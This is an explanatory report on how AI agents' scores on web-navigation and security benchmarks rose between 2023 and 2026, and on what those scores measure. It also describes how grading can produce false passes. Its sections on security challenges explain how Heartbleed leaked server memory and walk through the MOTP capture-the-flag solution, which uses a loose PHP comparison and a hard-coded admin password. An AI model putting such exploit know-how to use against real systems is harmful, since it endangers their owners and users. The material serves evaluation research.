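# Benchmark scores of AI agents in web navigation and security repair: how fast they have risen and what they measure

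## What the benchmarks are and where the headline figures come from

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. An agent here is a language model connected to software that carries out its actions, step by step, on a website, a computer or a body of code. To succeed, it must do something such as publish a forum post, change a setting or steal a string from a server, rather than only give an answer as in an ordinary language-model test. Two of the best-known benchmarks are *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which has 812 tasks on working imitations of everyday websites, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which has 40 security challenges from hacking competitions.

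The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that agents' scores on WebArena rose from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, compared with 78.2% for people. Scores on Cybench rose from 15% in 2024 to 93% in the latest results, the steepest rise among the agent benchmarks in the survey.

The 93% figure comes from Cybench, whose 40 tasks are all capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to obtain a hidden string (the flag) from a vulnerable system or file. The agent breaks into the system or breaks a cipher, but it doesn't fix the flaw. Stanford HAI's full report describes the tasks correctly and suggests that challenges of this kind may suit current agents. Many readers, though, will have seen only the short version, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), which says that agents "handling cybersecurity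 issues solved problems 93% of the time". Anyone who looks after a company's software will take "issues" to mean flaws in that software and "solved" to mean fixed.

### Who produced the numbers

Stanford HAI ran neither test. Its WebArena curve comes from a public spreadsheet in which teams list their results. Steel.dev's *WebArena* page, an annotated copy of that list from May 2026, attributes the 74.3% to WebTactix, a system built around the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2, whose developers reported the number themselves. The same entry gives the count as 594 of 812 tasks, which is 73.2%. The stated 74.34% is 594 divided by 799. Thirteen tasks may have been dropped from the count, or someone may have made a copying error. The one-point difference hardly affects the rise of nearly sixty points, but it matters a good deal to the claim that agents are within four points of people.

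The human figure behind that claim is also weak. It comes from five computer science graduate students, whom Zhou and colleagues asked to do one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24%, or 133 tasks, and took 110 seconds on average. About half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving the work incomplete, such as giving only a customer's name when the task asked for name and email. If each task counts as one independent trial, the standard error on the human score is about three percentage points. The gap between the best agent and "human performance" is not much larger than that, and the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

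The survey's starting value for Cybench, 15%, is slightly lower than the figure in the original paper. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks in one attempt each, or seven out of 40. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the two figures differ by one task.

The 93% probably comes from the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the model's developer, Anthropic, published its test results. It reports an average of 0.93, but the survey cites only the Cybench leaderboard, so the match does not confirm the source. Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure and time constraints. The average over all 40 would be between 86%, if the model failed all three, and 93.5%, if it solved them. Anthropic also declared the test saturated, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum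 that the benchmark no longer separates one agent from another.

### One web task, from instruction to verdict

One of the 812 WebArena instructions is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The task consists of this instruction, a starting state and a rule for success. The environment is whatever the agent can act on, which here is a forum modelled on Reddit. The forum is self-hosted, meaning the tester runs it on their own machine and can reset it to the same state before every attempt.

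At each step the model receives the instruction, the address of the current page, the open tabs and the content of the page as a text list in which every button and field has a number. It replies with an action, for example a click on element 1582. Software carries out the click in a browser, captures the page that results and calls the model again. Zhang and colleagues wrote this loop down for Cybench in three lines, and it fits the forum task just as well:

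$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $r_t$ the model's reply, $a_t$ the action within it, $s_t$ the state of the environment and $o_t$ the resulting observation. The language model runs inside Act. Nearly everything else belongs to the scaffold (some papers call it a harness), the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the control loop. The scaffold determines how much of the past stays in $m_t$, which actions are available and when the agent stops trying. In the Cybench experiments, the memory held only the first prompt and the last three exchanges. A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and WebTactix's 74.3% is not a score for DeepSeek v3.2 alone.

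Suppose the agent finds the New York forum, opens the form, types the question, submits it and stops. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt counts as a success. For this task, the grader is a short program that checks whether the address of the latest post contains "/f/nyc" and whether its text contains "a car in NYC". If both hold, the attempt scores 1, and otherwise 0. Zhou and colleagues chose not to grade the agent's route because most web tasks have several valid routes, and comparing clicks with a reference solution would penalize agents for taking a different one.

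A rule this simple can produce both false fails and false passes. It fails a post in the right forum that asks "Do New Yorkers need to own a car?", although most people would accept it, and it passes a post that offers "a car in NYC" for sale. Other WebArena tasks require an answer in words, which the grader compares with a stored one. Sometimes a second language model, called a model judge, decides whether the two mean the same thing. The company ServiceNow has since released WebArena-Verified, a version with audited tasks and answers, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as more stable than the original.

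The success rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. With $N$ tasks and a verdict $g_i$ of 0 or 1 on each,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i .$$

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves with one attempt per task. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of $k$ attempts. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and a 72.9% chance of solving it all three times. Anthropic's Cybench result shows how pass@k raises a score. The average over single attempts was 93%, but the score was 100% when a task counted as solved after one success in 30 trials.

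### The vocabulary of software flaws

Security benchmarks need a few more terms, which the Heartbleed bug illustrates. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what the software's makers meant to prevent. Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of web traffic, and researchers disclosed it in 2014. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The server did not check the stated length, so a sender who claimed 64 kilobytes but sent only a few bytes got back those bytes and whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

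Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue in which each entry is one particular flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, so many CVEs can share one CWE. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160, and its type is CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should use.

A proof-of-concept input, or PoC, is an input that triggers a known vulnerability. For Heartbleed, it is the message with the false length. Many PoCs crash the program, which makes them easy to notice, but an ordinary server keeps running normally after receiving Heartbleed's. Developers can catch such cases with a sanitizer, a tool they build into a test version of a program to report memory errors the moment they occur. They often pair it with fuzzing, which automatically generates huge numbers of test inputs in the hope that one triggers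 the sanitizer.

A patch is a code change that removes a flaw. The OpenSSL developers' patch compares the stated length with the real one and discards messages where the two differ. A benchmark's reference patch is the fix it treats as correct, usually the developers' own.

### Challenge, discovery, exploit, repair

"Cybersecurity" scores can refer to four rather different jobs, and skill at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

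To solve a Cybench challenge, an agent must identify and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve hidden flags, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. One task, MOTP, comes from a Hong Kong competition and has a login page that requires several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source files. One file contains the username and password (both "admin"). Another checks the codes with PHP's loose comparison operator, `==`, which treats the value "true" as equal to almost any text. An agent that notices both can log in with "true" in place of each code and read the flag. It then submits the flag and the grader compares it with the stored string, which ends the task. The survey's 93% is what Cybench's website calls the unguided rate, meaning the agent gets no intermediate questions to guide it.

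MOTP's designer made it solvable, so the player knows that a way in exists. Someone looking for a flaw in ordinary software has no such assurance. The code may run to millions of lines and contain any number of flaws or none, and the searcher has to produce a report, ideally with a proof of concept (PoC).

Exploiting a flaw means turning it into something an attacker can use, such as control over the machine, which can be much harder than triggering it. ExploitBench tests this in 41 environments with catalogued vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's makers for checking. It reports that every language model tested could trigger the given flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward made any progress towards the building blocks of an attack inside V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

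Security repair, also called remediation, means changing software so that a vulnerability is gone and the software still works. One benchmark for it, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1*, tests "finding and patching security bugs" and had a top score of 80.36% in November 2026. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to Cybench, and the two benchmarks' percentages are not comparable.

Cybench's 93% doesn't show whether agents that can find a flaw can also fix it, because they have nowhere to submit a fix. In MOTP, which has only a handful of files and no users, finding the flaw is nearly enough to fix it. The repair is to add a third equals sign, which makes the comparison strict, and to take the password out of the source file. In a large program, other code may depend on the behaviour that the fix changes, and a repairer learns little about that from knowing how to get in.

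### Why a break-in proves itself and a repair does not

The difference between attack and repair goes deeper than subject matter. It affects how far anyone can trust the score. Write $P$ for a program, $x$ for an input and $\text{bad}(P,x)$ for the statement that $x$ triggers the flaw in $P$. An attacker has to establish

$$\exists x:\ \text{bad}(P,x),$$

and a single working input does it. In a capture-the-flag task the proof is more compact still, since the flag is a string that the agent could hardly guess. Zhang and colleagues put a dummy flag in the files they hand to the agent and keep the real one on the server, so that reading the files is not enough. A correct flag can still come from the wrong place, say from a published solution that was in the model's training data, but the grader will seldom be wrong about whether the agent produced it.

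Whoever repairs $P$ into $P'$ makes a much larger claim:

$$\forall x:\ \neg\,\text{bad}(P',x), \qquad \text{and} \qquad P'(x)=P(x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ that } P \text{ handled properly.}$$

No finite number of test runs establishes this for a program of realistic size. Running the PoC again checks only one value of $x$. If the PoC claims a length of exactly 64 kilobytes, a Heartbleed patch that rejects only that length will stop it, but an attacker who claims 63 can still exploit the bug. Another patch might delete the echo function altogether, which stops the attack but breaks any software that relied on the function. Both patches pass a grader that only replays the PoC, and the second fails only if the grader also runs the project's own tests and those tests cover the echo function. Comparing the text of the patch with the reference patch doesn't solve the problem either, since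 a correct fix can take many forms.

The flag score is graded more reliably than the patch score but is less relevant to defence. A score of 93% on flags is good evidence that the agent obtained them. Patching is the work defenders need, but how much an 80% score on it means depends on how thoroughly the grader tried to break each patch.

Each of these percentages is an average over a selected set of tasks, for one pairing of model and scaffold, as judged by one grader. Whether a higher average means a more dependable agent depends on the tasks, the grader, what the model saw in training, where the gain came from, and whether the agent would succeed again on the next attempt.

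## How fast web-navigation scores have risen

Stanford HAI's WebArena curve connects record scores. Each record comes from one model in one scaffold, and the next usually comes from a different team using a different model and scaffold. The table below lists eleven of these records, starting with the 2023 GPT-4 baseline.

Scores and models for the later 2024 rows come from a comparison in *WebOperator* (2025). Those for the first three results of 2026 come from a survey of agent software, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *WebNavigator* (2026) names the model behind SteP. The scores for SteP and Operator, and most of the column on hints, come from *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026), which sorts several systems by the help their prompts contain. "Site" means that the prompt explains the buttons and menus of the test websites, and "answer format" means that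 it explains only what form an answer should take. Systems that *cotomi Act* does not sort appear as "not classified".

| Date | Success rate | System and who ran it | Model | What the scaffold adds | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | 14.41% | Baseline (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Reasoning before each action | General browser rules |
| 2024 | 33.5% | SteP (ASAPP Research) | GPT-4 Turbo | A stack of prompts for smaller jobs | Site |
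| Aug 2024 | 37.2% | WebPilot (its developers) | GPT-4o | Search over possible next steps | Not classified |
| Oct 2024 | 45.7% | AgentOccam (Amazon) | GPT-4 Turbo | Simplified pages and actions, and a judge | Not classified |
| Nov 2024 | 53.0% | ScribeAgent (its developers) | GPT-4o | A second model trained on private browsing data | Not classified |
| Early 2025 | 58.1% | Operator (OpenAI) | Computer-Using Agent | OpenAI's own browser control | Site |
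| Mar 2025 | 61.7% | CUGA (IBM) | Unnamed | A planner and specialised sub-agents | Site |
| Jan 2026 | 71.2% | ColorBrowserAgent (MadeAgents) | GPT-5 | Adaptive memory | Not classified |
| Feb 2026 | 71.6% | OpAgent (CodeFuse AI) | Gemini 3 Pro | Separate planning, clicking and checking roles | Site |
| Early 2026 | 74.3% | WebTactix (anonymous team) | DeepSeek V3.2 | Parallel trials of several actions | Not classified |
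| May 2026 | 75.7% | cotomi Act (NEC) | Unnamed | Page changes in words, a vote on each action | Answer format |

In every row, the team that built the scaffold also ran the test. The table omits four company results because Steel.dev's list doesn't date them: Jace AI's 57.1%, Narada AI's 64.2%, DeepSky's 66.9%, and the 68.0% that GBOX AI obtained by connecting its own tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the last three were records when they appeared, they date from the ten months between CUGA and ColorBrowserAgent. The only public source for DeepSky's score is the community spreadsheet.

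The same scores also differ between sources. Steel.dev puts the 2023 baseline at 14.9%, half a point above the figure in the original paper. It lists GPT-4 in BrowserGym, a common framework for testing web agents, at 23.5%, whereas *WebOperator* gives 15.0%. A later version of Steel.dev's list marks 13 of the tasks as "N/A". WebTactix's developers evidently left those out of the count, which explains the odd arithmetic behind its 74.34%. Counting them as failures would increase cotomi Act's lead over WebTactix from 1.4 points to 2.5.

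### When the record rose fastest

Between July 2023 and March 2025, the record rose by 47 points, or about 2.4 points a month. Over the next 14 months, it rose by another 14 points. It rose fastest in autumn 2024, from 37.2% to 53.0% in three months.

The slowdown is partly due to the fact that a success rate can't pass 100%, so a system that already solves most tasks has fewer points left to gain. The share of failed tasks fell from 85.6% to 38.3% in the first period, or roughly 3.9% a month, and then to 24.3% in the second, or roughly 3.2% a month. By this measure progress slowed only a little, although both rates depend on a handful of record results from different teams.

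Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on desktop computers, rose later and faster than scores on WebArena. Stanford HAI reports a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3% on a chart that covers only 2024 and 2025. Humans score about 72%. WebArena scores rose by a similar number of points between 2023 and early 2026.

The WebArena series can't show how much of the gain came from better models. AgentOccam beat WebPilot by 8.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than WebPilot's GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 13% in the original scaffold, according to Steel.dev, and 37% in WebPilot.

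GPT-4's starting score on WebArena depended on whether the prompt included one sentence. Zhou and colleagues first told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible. WebArena contains a few impossible tasks, such as finding a shop's telephone number when the site doesn't give one, and the percentages in the paper imply that there are 36. With the instruction, GPT-4 recognised 28 of them, but it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70% overall. Without the instruction, it recognised only 16 but completed more of the feasible tasks and scored 14.41%, or 117 of 812 tasks.

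The CUGA record has the best-documented history. *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM developed the system on WebArena's own tasks. The team began with a simple loop of planning, acting and observing, which completed 15% of a first sample of 22 tasks. They then repeatedly studied the failures, changed the software and tested it on a larger sample, first 44 tasks, then 90, 190 and finally all 812.

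The team's first big change was to split the planner into one agent that broke a task into parts and tracked progress, and others that worked out the individual clicks. The system then completed 37.8% of the 44-task sample. Many of the remaining failures happened because the system located the wrong button or pop-up windows covered the page, so the team added screenshots, immediate feedback after each click and a separate agent for extracting information. Later, they had the software explore each website in advance and give the planner something like a site map.

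By the 190-task stage, the sample covered every template in the benchmark. The final score of 61.7% therefore includes tasks the team had already used to tune CUGA, so it partly measures how well the system fits these particular websites. Marreed and colleagues describe this process openly and present it as an efficient way to improve an agent. Other teams near the top very likely also studied their failures on the public tasks.

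The systems of 2026 rely on equally elaborate software. *OpAgent* (2026) trained its own web model, which reached 38.1% when one success in five attempts was enough. Its 71.6% comes from a larger system built on Gemini 3 Pro, in which separate components plan, find the right element on the page, check the outcome and summarise the work so far. *WebTactix* tries several candidate actions in parallel browser tabs. A planning agent summarises each resulting page, and a decision agent compares the summaries and picks the most promising branch. This approach usually isn't possible for tasks like buying a plane ticket, where each attempt would be a real purchase.

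After each action, NEC's system, cotomi Act, gives its model a short description of what changed on the page, so the model doesn't have to reread old pages. It also samples possible next actions, typically up to five, and carries out the most common one. This voting and splitting some tasks among parallel sub-agents together raised the score from 74.4% to 75.7%, a gain of about eleven tasks.

Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's automatic scorer marked some failures as successes and some successes as failures, so three people checked every verdict. Their result is therefore not strictly comparable with the automatically graded rows. It suggests that grading errors can't account for much of this system's remaining 24% failure rate, although broken websites or badly worded tasks still could.

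From January to July 2026, the leading results stayed between 71% and 76%. One of them, 73.6%, came from Qwen-UI-Agent, a system from the Chinese Qwen family whose model is small by current standards, at 27 billion parameters (*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, 2026). Its developers also corrected the reference answers by hand before grading, and they note that the team behind Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, had used a corrected set-up too. Other recent systems score well below the record. *WebChallenger* (2026), which uses publicly downloadable models without further training, reached 56.3%, slightly less than Operator in early 2025.

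### What the human baseline measures

The human score of 78.24% comes from five computer science students, who covered only 170 of the benchmark's 241 task templates. They were given largely the same instructions as GPT-4, including the sentence about impossible tasks that lowered GPT-4's score by almost three points. The paper's percentages imply that the students answered 59 of 79 questions correctly and completed 74 of 91 other tasks. They recognised all seven tasks in the sample that were impossible by design.

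Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have scored differently. Many tasks require special knowledge, such as what a merge request is (a proposal to add code to a shared project), which computer science students are more likely to have than most web users. But someone who runs an online shop would probably do better than a student on the shop-administration tasks. In describing the experiment, they don't say who or what graded the students, so it is unclear whether the students faced the same automatic checks as the agents.

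A more careful person would have scored above 78%, since misreadings and incomplete answers caused about half of the students' mistakes. *WebATLAS* (2025) instead treats 78% as a limit, arguing that many of the tasks "cannot be performed" because people completed only that share. Faulty tasks or graders may well put the real maximum below 100%, but we can't determine it from the human average.

The students' score is also hard to compare with an agent's because the students attempted only 170 of the 812 tasks. Oyamada and colleagues give scores for four systems on both the full benchmark and this subset, and all four did better on the subset: SteP by 7.3 points, CUGA by 2.6, OpAgent by 3.3 and cotomi Act by 4.7. The students' tasks were therefore apparently easier than the full set. If WebTactix gained a similar amount on the subset, its four-point gap would mostly or entirely disappear.

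On that subset, cotomi Act scored 80.4%, and Oyamada and colleagues conclude that it exceeds the human baseline of 78.24%. The lead is about four tasks. The agent and the students may not have been tested on exactly the same tasks, since NEC counts 179 in the human subset, while 78.24% corresponds to 133 out of 170. NEC also used the published human score, so its annotators corrected the grading for the agent but not for the students.

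Chance adds more uncertainty. If tasks again count as independent trials, WebTactix's score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the students. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{3.2^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 3.5 \text{ points},$$

so a 95% interval for the gap runs from about three points in the agent's favour to eleven in the students'. The true interval is wider, because only five people took part and tasks from the same template resemble each other.

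"Within four points of humans" can therefore mean that the best systems complete about as many of these tasks as a computer science student working at an ordinary pace, and that we can't tell from the data which is ahead. The figure compares only averages, so the students and the agents may have failed on quite different tasks. An agent that edits the wrong product also poses a different kind of risk from a student who misreads a question.

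### Scores on live websites

WebArena's sites stay the same between tests, unlike real websites, which change constantly. Two other benchmarks use live sites. The older one, WebVoyager, has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. GPT-4 did much better on it from the start than on WebArena. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) reports that the original WebVoyager agent scored 44.3% when it read pages as text and 59.1% when it saw screenshots. Another GPT-4 agent, WILBUR, reached 52.6%, and Agent-E reached 73.1%. Later agents have passed 80%. The WebVoyager curve looks flatter than WebArena's, even where the agents are similar, because the first agent already solved more than half of the tasks, which left less room for scores to rise.

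Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Its scores differ in who ran the test and who judged the result:

| Who ran and graded it | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the developers, graded by people | WebChallenger, open-weight models (June 2026) | 51.0% |
| Reported by the developers | WebNavigator, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2026) | 52.7% |
| Reported by the developers | WebNavigator, GPT-4o (March 2026) | 41.3% |
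| Run independently, probably graded by a model | SeeAct, GPT-5 (model of August 2025) | 42.33% |

WebNavigator leads WebChallenger by five of 300 tasks, or about 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of each score is nearly three points, so this lead would be too small to show that WebNavigator is better even if the same grader had judged both systems.

The independent result comes from Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, whose team reproduces every entry. The page doesn't list the grader, but human grading is unlikely because the 22 entries amount to 6,600 task attempts. Because one team ran every entry, this leaderboard is the best place to look for a trend on live sites, and the trend is modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a best score of 39.33%. GPT-5, released that August, solved nine more of the 300 tasks. Most entries come from a single run, so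 that difference could be luck. Over roughly the same half-year, the highest public score on WebArena was still rising by a few points at a time.

Princeton HAL has since stopped adding new models in order to study reliability, and the other series also end before the current generation. The developers of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Spark do not seem to have published scores for them on WebArena, its audited version WebArena-Verified, Online-Mind2Web or WebVoyager. NEC used 82 WebArena-Verified tasks to compare scaffold designs, but with a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, whose score rose from 40.6% to about 54% with the best design.

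*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a successor to WebArena with new tasks, provides the closest to a current result. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications. Both scored 62.3%. This is lower than the 75.7% reached on WebArena, but it doesn't mean that web agents got worse, because the websites, tasks and graders are all different. The flat stretch in WebArena scores in 2026 is weak evidence of a limit, because it doesn't include the year's strongest models.

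## How fast security scores have risen, in challenges and in repair

On Cybench, the capture-the-flag benchmark that the survey's 93% comes from, the best score rose from 17.5% in August 2024 to 100% in April 2026. The best score on WebArena is still below 80% after almost three years. Progress in repairing software is harder to judge, because scores rose by more than 60 points on one benchmark and by about 20 on another that checks patches more thoroughly.

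### Cybench, from 2024 to saturation

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's 40 tasks from four hacking competitions held from 2022 to 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and miscellaneous problems. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

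First solve time is more objective than a difficulty label that an organiser assigns in advance, but it doesn't measure how long a typical professional would need. It is only the fastest team's time, the members of that team may have worked on the problem together, and times from different competitions are hard to compare.

In 2024, the time the fastest human team took to solve a task predicted the agents' results well. Without intermediate questions to guide them, none of the eight models solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task, Robust CBC, took people 136 times that long. It requires combining several cryptographic ideas, and the models failed even when the questions pointed them to the right kind of attack. Each agent also had only one attempt of at most 15 steps, and the model could read only 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

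| Model | Score | Tasks | Attempts per task | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini (January 2025 version) | 25% | 40 | 1 | Princeton HAL |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 | 30, averaged | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79%, later revised to 89% | 37, later 35 | 30, averaged | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93%, later revised to 100% | 37, later 35 | 30, averaged | Anthropic |
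| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 | 10, averaged | Anthropic |

The o3-mini score, which tops Princeton HAL's Cybench leaderboard, is the only later result from a tester that doesn't develop models. It beats the 2024 record by three tasks. Most of the rise therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic gave those models better tools than the 2024 agents had, including a code editor, several terminals at once and standard hacking software such as Ghidra, which helps to reverse-engineer compiled programs.

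The revised scores appeared in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had found that its grader sometimes marked correct submissions as wrong, even though it only had to compare two strings. Anthropic had also reduced the set to 35 tasks, so we can't tell how much of each revision comes from the corrected grading. The 93% that the survey reports was probably too low for the tasks the model attempted.

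The revision also means the benchmark was saturated earlier. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already solved 89% of it by the corrected count. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated three months later, when it released Opus 4.6.

Saturation applies only to the strongest models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, and three others, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Even with ten attempts per task, the four models solved only 17% to 27% of Cybench. The report treats these scores as a sign of the limits of "frontier LLMs" in professional security work, but Anthropic had published its 93% score three months earlier. The low scores show that many models in use are far behind the best ones, so the 93% does not describe AI agents in general.

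Developers now use tests other than Cybench to distinguish between their best models. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's summary of the cyber results lists ExploitBench and three other tests of work on real software, but not Cybench.

### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses flaws from real software, and its scores still had room to rise when Cybench scores no longer did. Its 1,507 flaws come from 188 open-source projects and were all found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software.

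In the main test, an agent gets the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, usually with its type and approximate location, and has to write a PoC for it. The grader runs the PoC on the old and fixed programs, both with a sanitizer. The old program must crash and the fixed one must not. Without the second condition, an agent could pass by triggering another bug.

Wang and colleagues cite a study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In their own tests, the best agent without extended reasoning used Claude Sonnet 4 and scored 17.9%. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it.

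Anthropic's later results are 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the best score rose by about 61 points in eight months. The testers and scaffolds changed over that period. Chance can't explain much of the rise, because with 1,507 tasks the standard error of each score is about one percentage point, compared with about six for a score of 17.5% on Cybench.

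Agents are given a description of each flaw, so the 83% doesn't measure what share of a program's flaws they would find on their own. CyberGym also has a version without descriptions. Wang and colleagues also had agents search 431 projects for new flaws, and the agents found 25.

Some inputs in the main test also crashed the fixed program. The team examined these inputs and found ten flaws that nobody had reported, as well as 17 old patches that professional developers had written and accepted but that had not fully removed the flaw.

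### Repair on SEC-bench and BountyBench

Repair scores have risen most on *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on 200 catalogued flaws from 29 open-source projects in C and C++, languages in which memory errors are common. An agent receives a description of the flaw, the source code and a working proof of concept (PoC). Its patch passes if the program still compiles and the same PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer report. The grader doesn't check whether the program's other functions still work.

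The best result in 2025 was 34.0%, or 68 of the 200 flaws, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, a publicly available scaffold. In September 2026, *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a new run of SEC-bench in which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of tasks, with a limit of $5 per task.

The task sets don't match. The 2025 paper has 200 tasks, all from the CVE catalogue, whereas the new run has 300 from CVE and OSS-Fuzz. The added tasks could be easier, but they can hardly explain a rise of 63 points. A score of 97.3% on 300 tasks means about eight failures. If the 300 include all the original 200, and if all eight failures fell among those, the score on the original tasks would still be

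$$\frac{200-8}{200} = 96\%.$$

The 2025 score is also a poor starting point for measuring security skill. Wrongly formatted patches accounted for 62% of OpenHands' failures across the models tested. In one case, it changed about 7,000 lines where the other two scaffolds changed fewer than ten. Later agents may have gained many points just by submitting patches that the grader could apply.

Scores also varied a good deal between runs. Lee and colleagues ran a cheaper combination, o3-mini in a scaffold called SWE-agent, five times. It averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. That variation is too large to rank the 2025 agents with confidence, though it is small compared with the later rise.

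The 97.3% score shows only that an agent can nearly always stop a known crash in a program that still compiles. A maintainer would want to know much more before accepting the patch. The agent has the PoC while it works, so it can run the grader's main test itself and revise the patch until it passes. The flaws and their fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

BountyBench, a benchmark from May 2025, had much higher patch scores from the start. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues used 40 flaws for which companies or open-source projects had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. To pass, a patch must stop a working attack without breaking the software's own tests or its server. Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, patched 90% of the flaws and Claude Code 87.5%. The team also built three simpler agents, which patched between 45% and 60%.

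BountyBench thus has a stricter check than SEC-bench, yet its scores from the same spring are far higher, probably because the security flaws it uses are easier to fix. In one BountyBench example, any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, could delete another user's project because the program never checked who owned it. One agent fixed this by adding a single condition to a database query. The flaws in SEC-bench are memory errors in programs that average 482,000 lines of code, and a program may crash far from the line that contains the mistake.

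When the same agents had to find a new flaw themselves, instead of being told which one to work on, none succeeded on more than two of the 40 tasks. Agents that were better at exploiting flaws weren't always better at patching them. The simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the most flaws, 67.5%, but patched fewer than Codex CLI, which exploited only 32.5%.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

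Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted new flaws in real open-source programs, so there were no published fixes for entrants to have memorised. Sanitizers determined whether an input triggered a flaw and whether a patch stopped it.

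DARPA announced that the systems at the August 2024 semifinal had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. At the final a year later, the systems found 77% and patched 61%. Both pairs of figures combine all teams' results, counting a flaw as patched if any system patched it, so a single system's share would be lower.

Team Atlanta, which went on to win the final, ran a basic patching agent 20 times on a semifinal task involving the web server nginx. Only five of the patches compiled. The agent had not seen two type definitions that were elsewhere in the code, and when the team supplied them, 18 out of 20 patches compiled.

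Official percentages and later studies use different totals for the number of flaws in the final. The official results are 54 flaws found (77%) and 43 patched (61%), which implies a total of 70. Shen and colleagues count 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, which would raise the same results to 86% and 68%. The organisers may have removed faulty or duplicate flaws before researchers reused the set.

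The contest and the later studies also measure different tasks. In the contest, a system had to find a flaw before it could patch it, and any flaw that every team missed lowered the patching share. In the later studies, each agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and only has to repair it. A contest result of 68% and a study result of 71% are therefore not directly comparable. Having to find the flaws made the contest harder, but pooling the results of seven teams made a high share easier to reach.

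### The same 63 crashes, a year apart

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) provides the most comparable series of repair scores. An earlier joint study of the contest had tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 63 crashes. Team Atlanta followed the same procedure with ten combinations of models and coding agents from February 2026, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro.

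Each agent received the source code, the input that caused the crash and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, software applied the patch, compiled the program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the input. If anything failed, the agent received the error and could try again. The team then read all 630 resulting patches, and a second person checked 456 of them. The team rejected a patch if it left the cause in place, introduced a new bug or changed how the program normally behaves.

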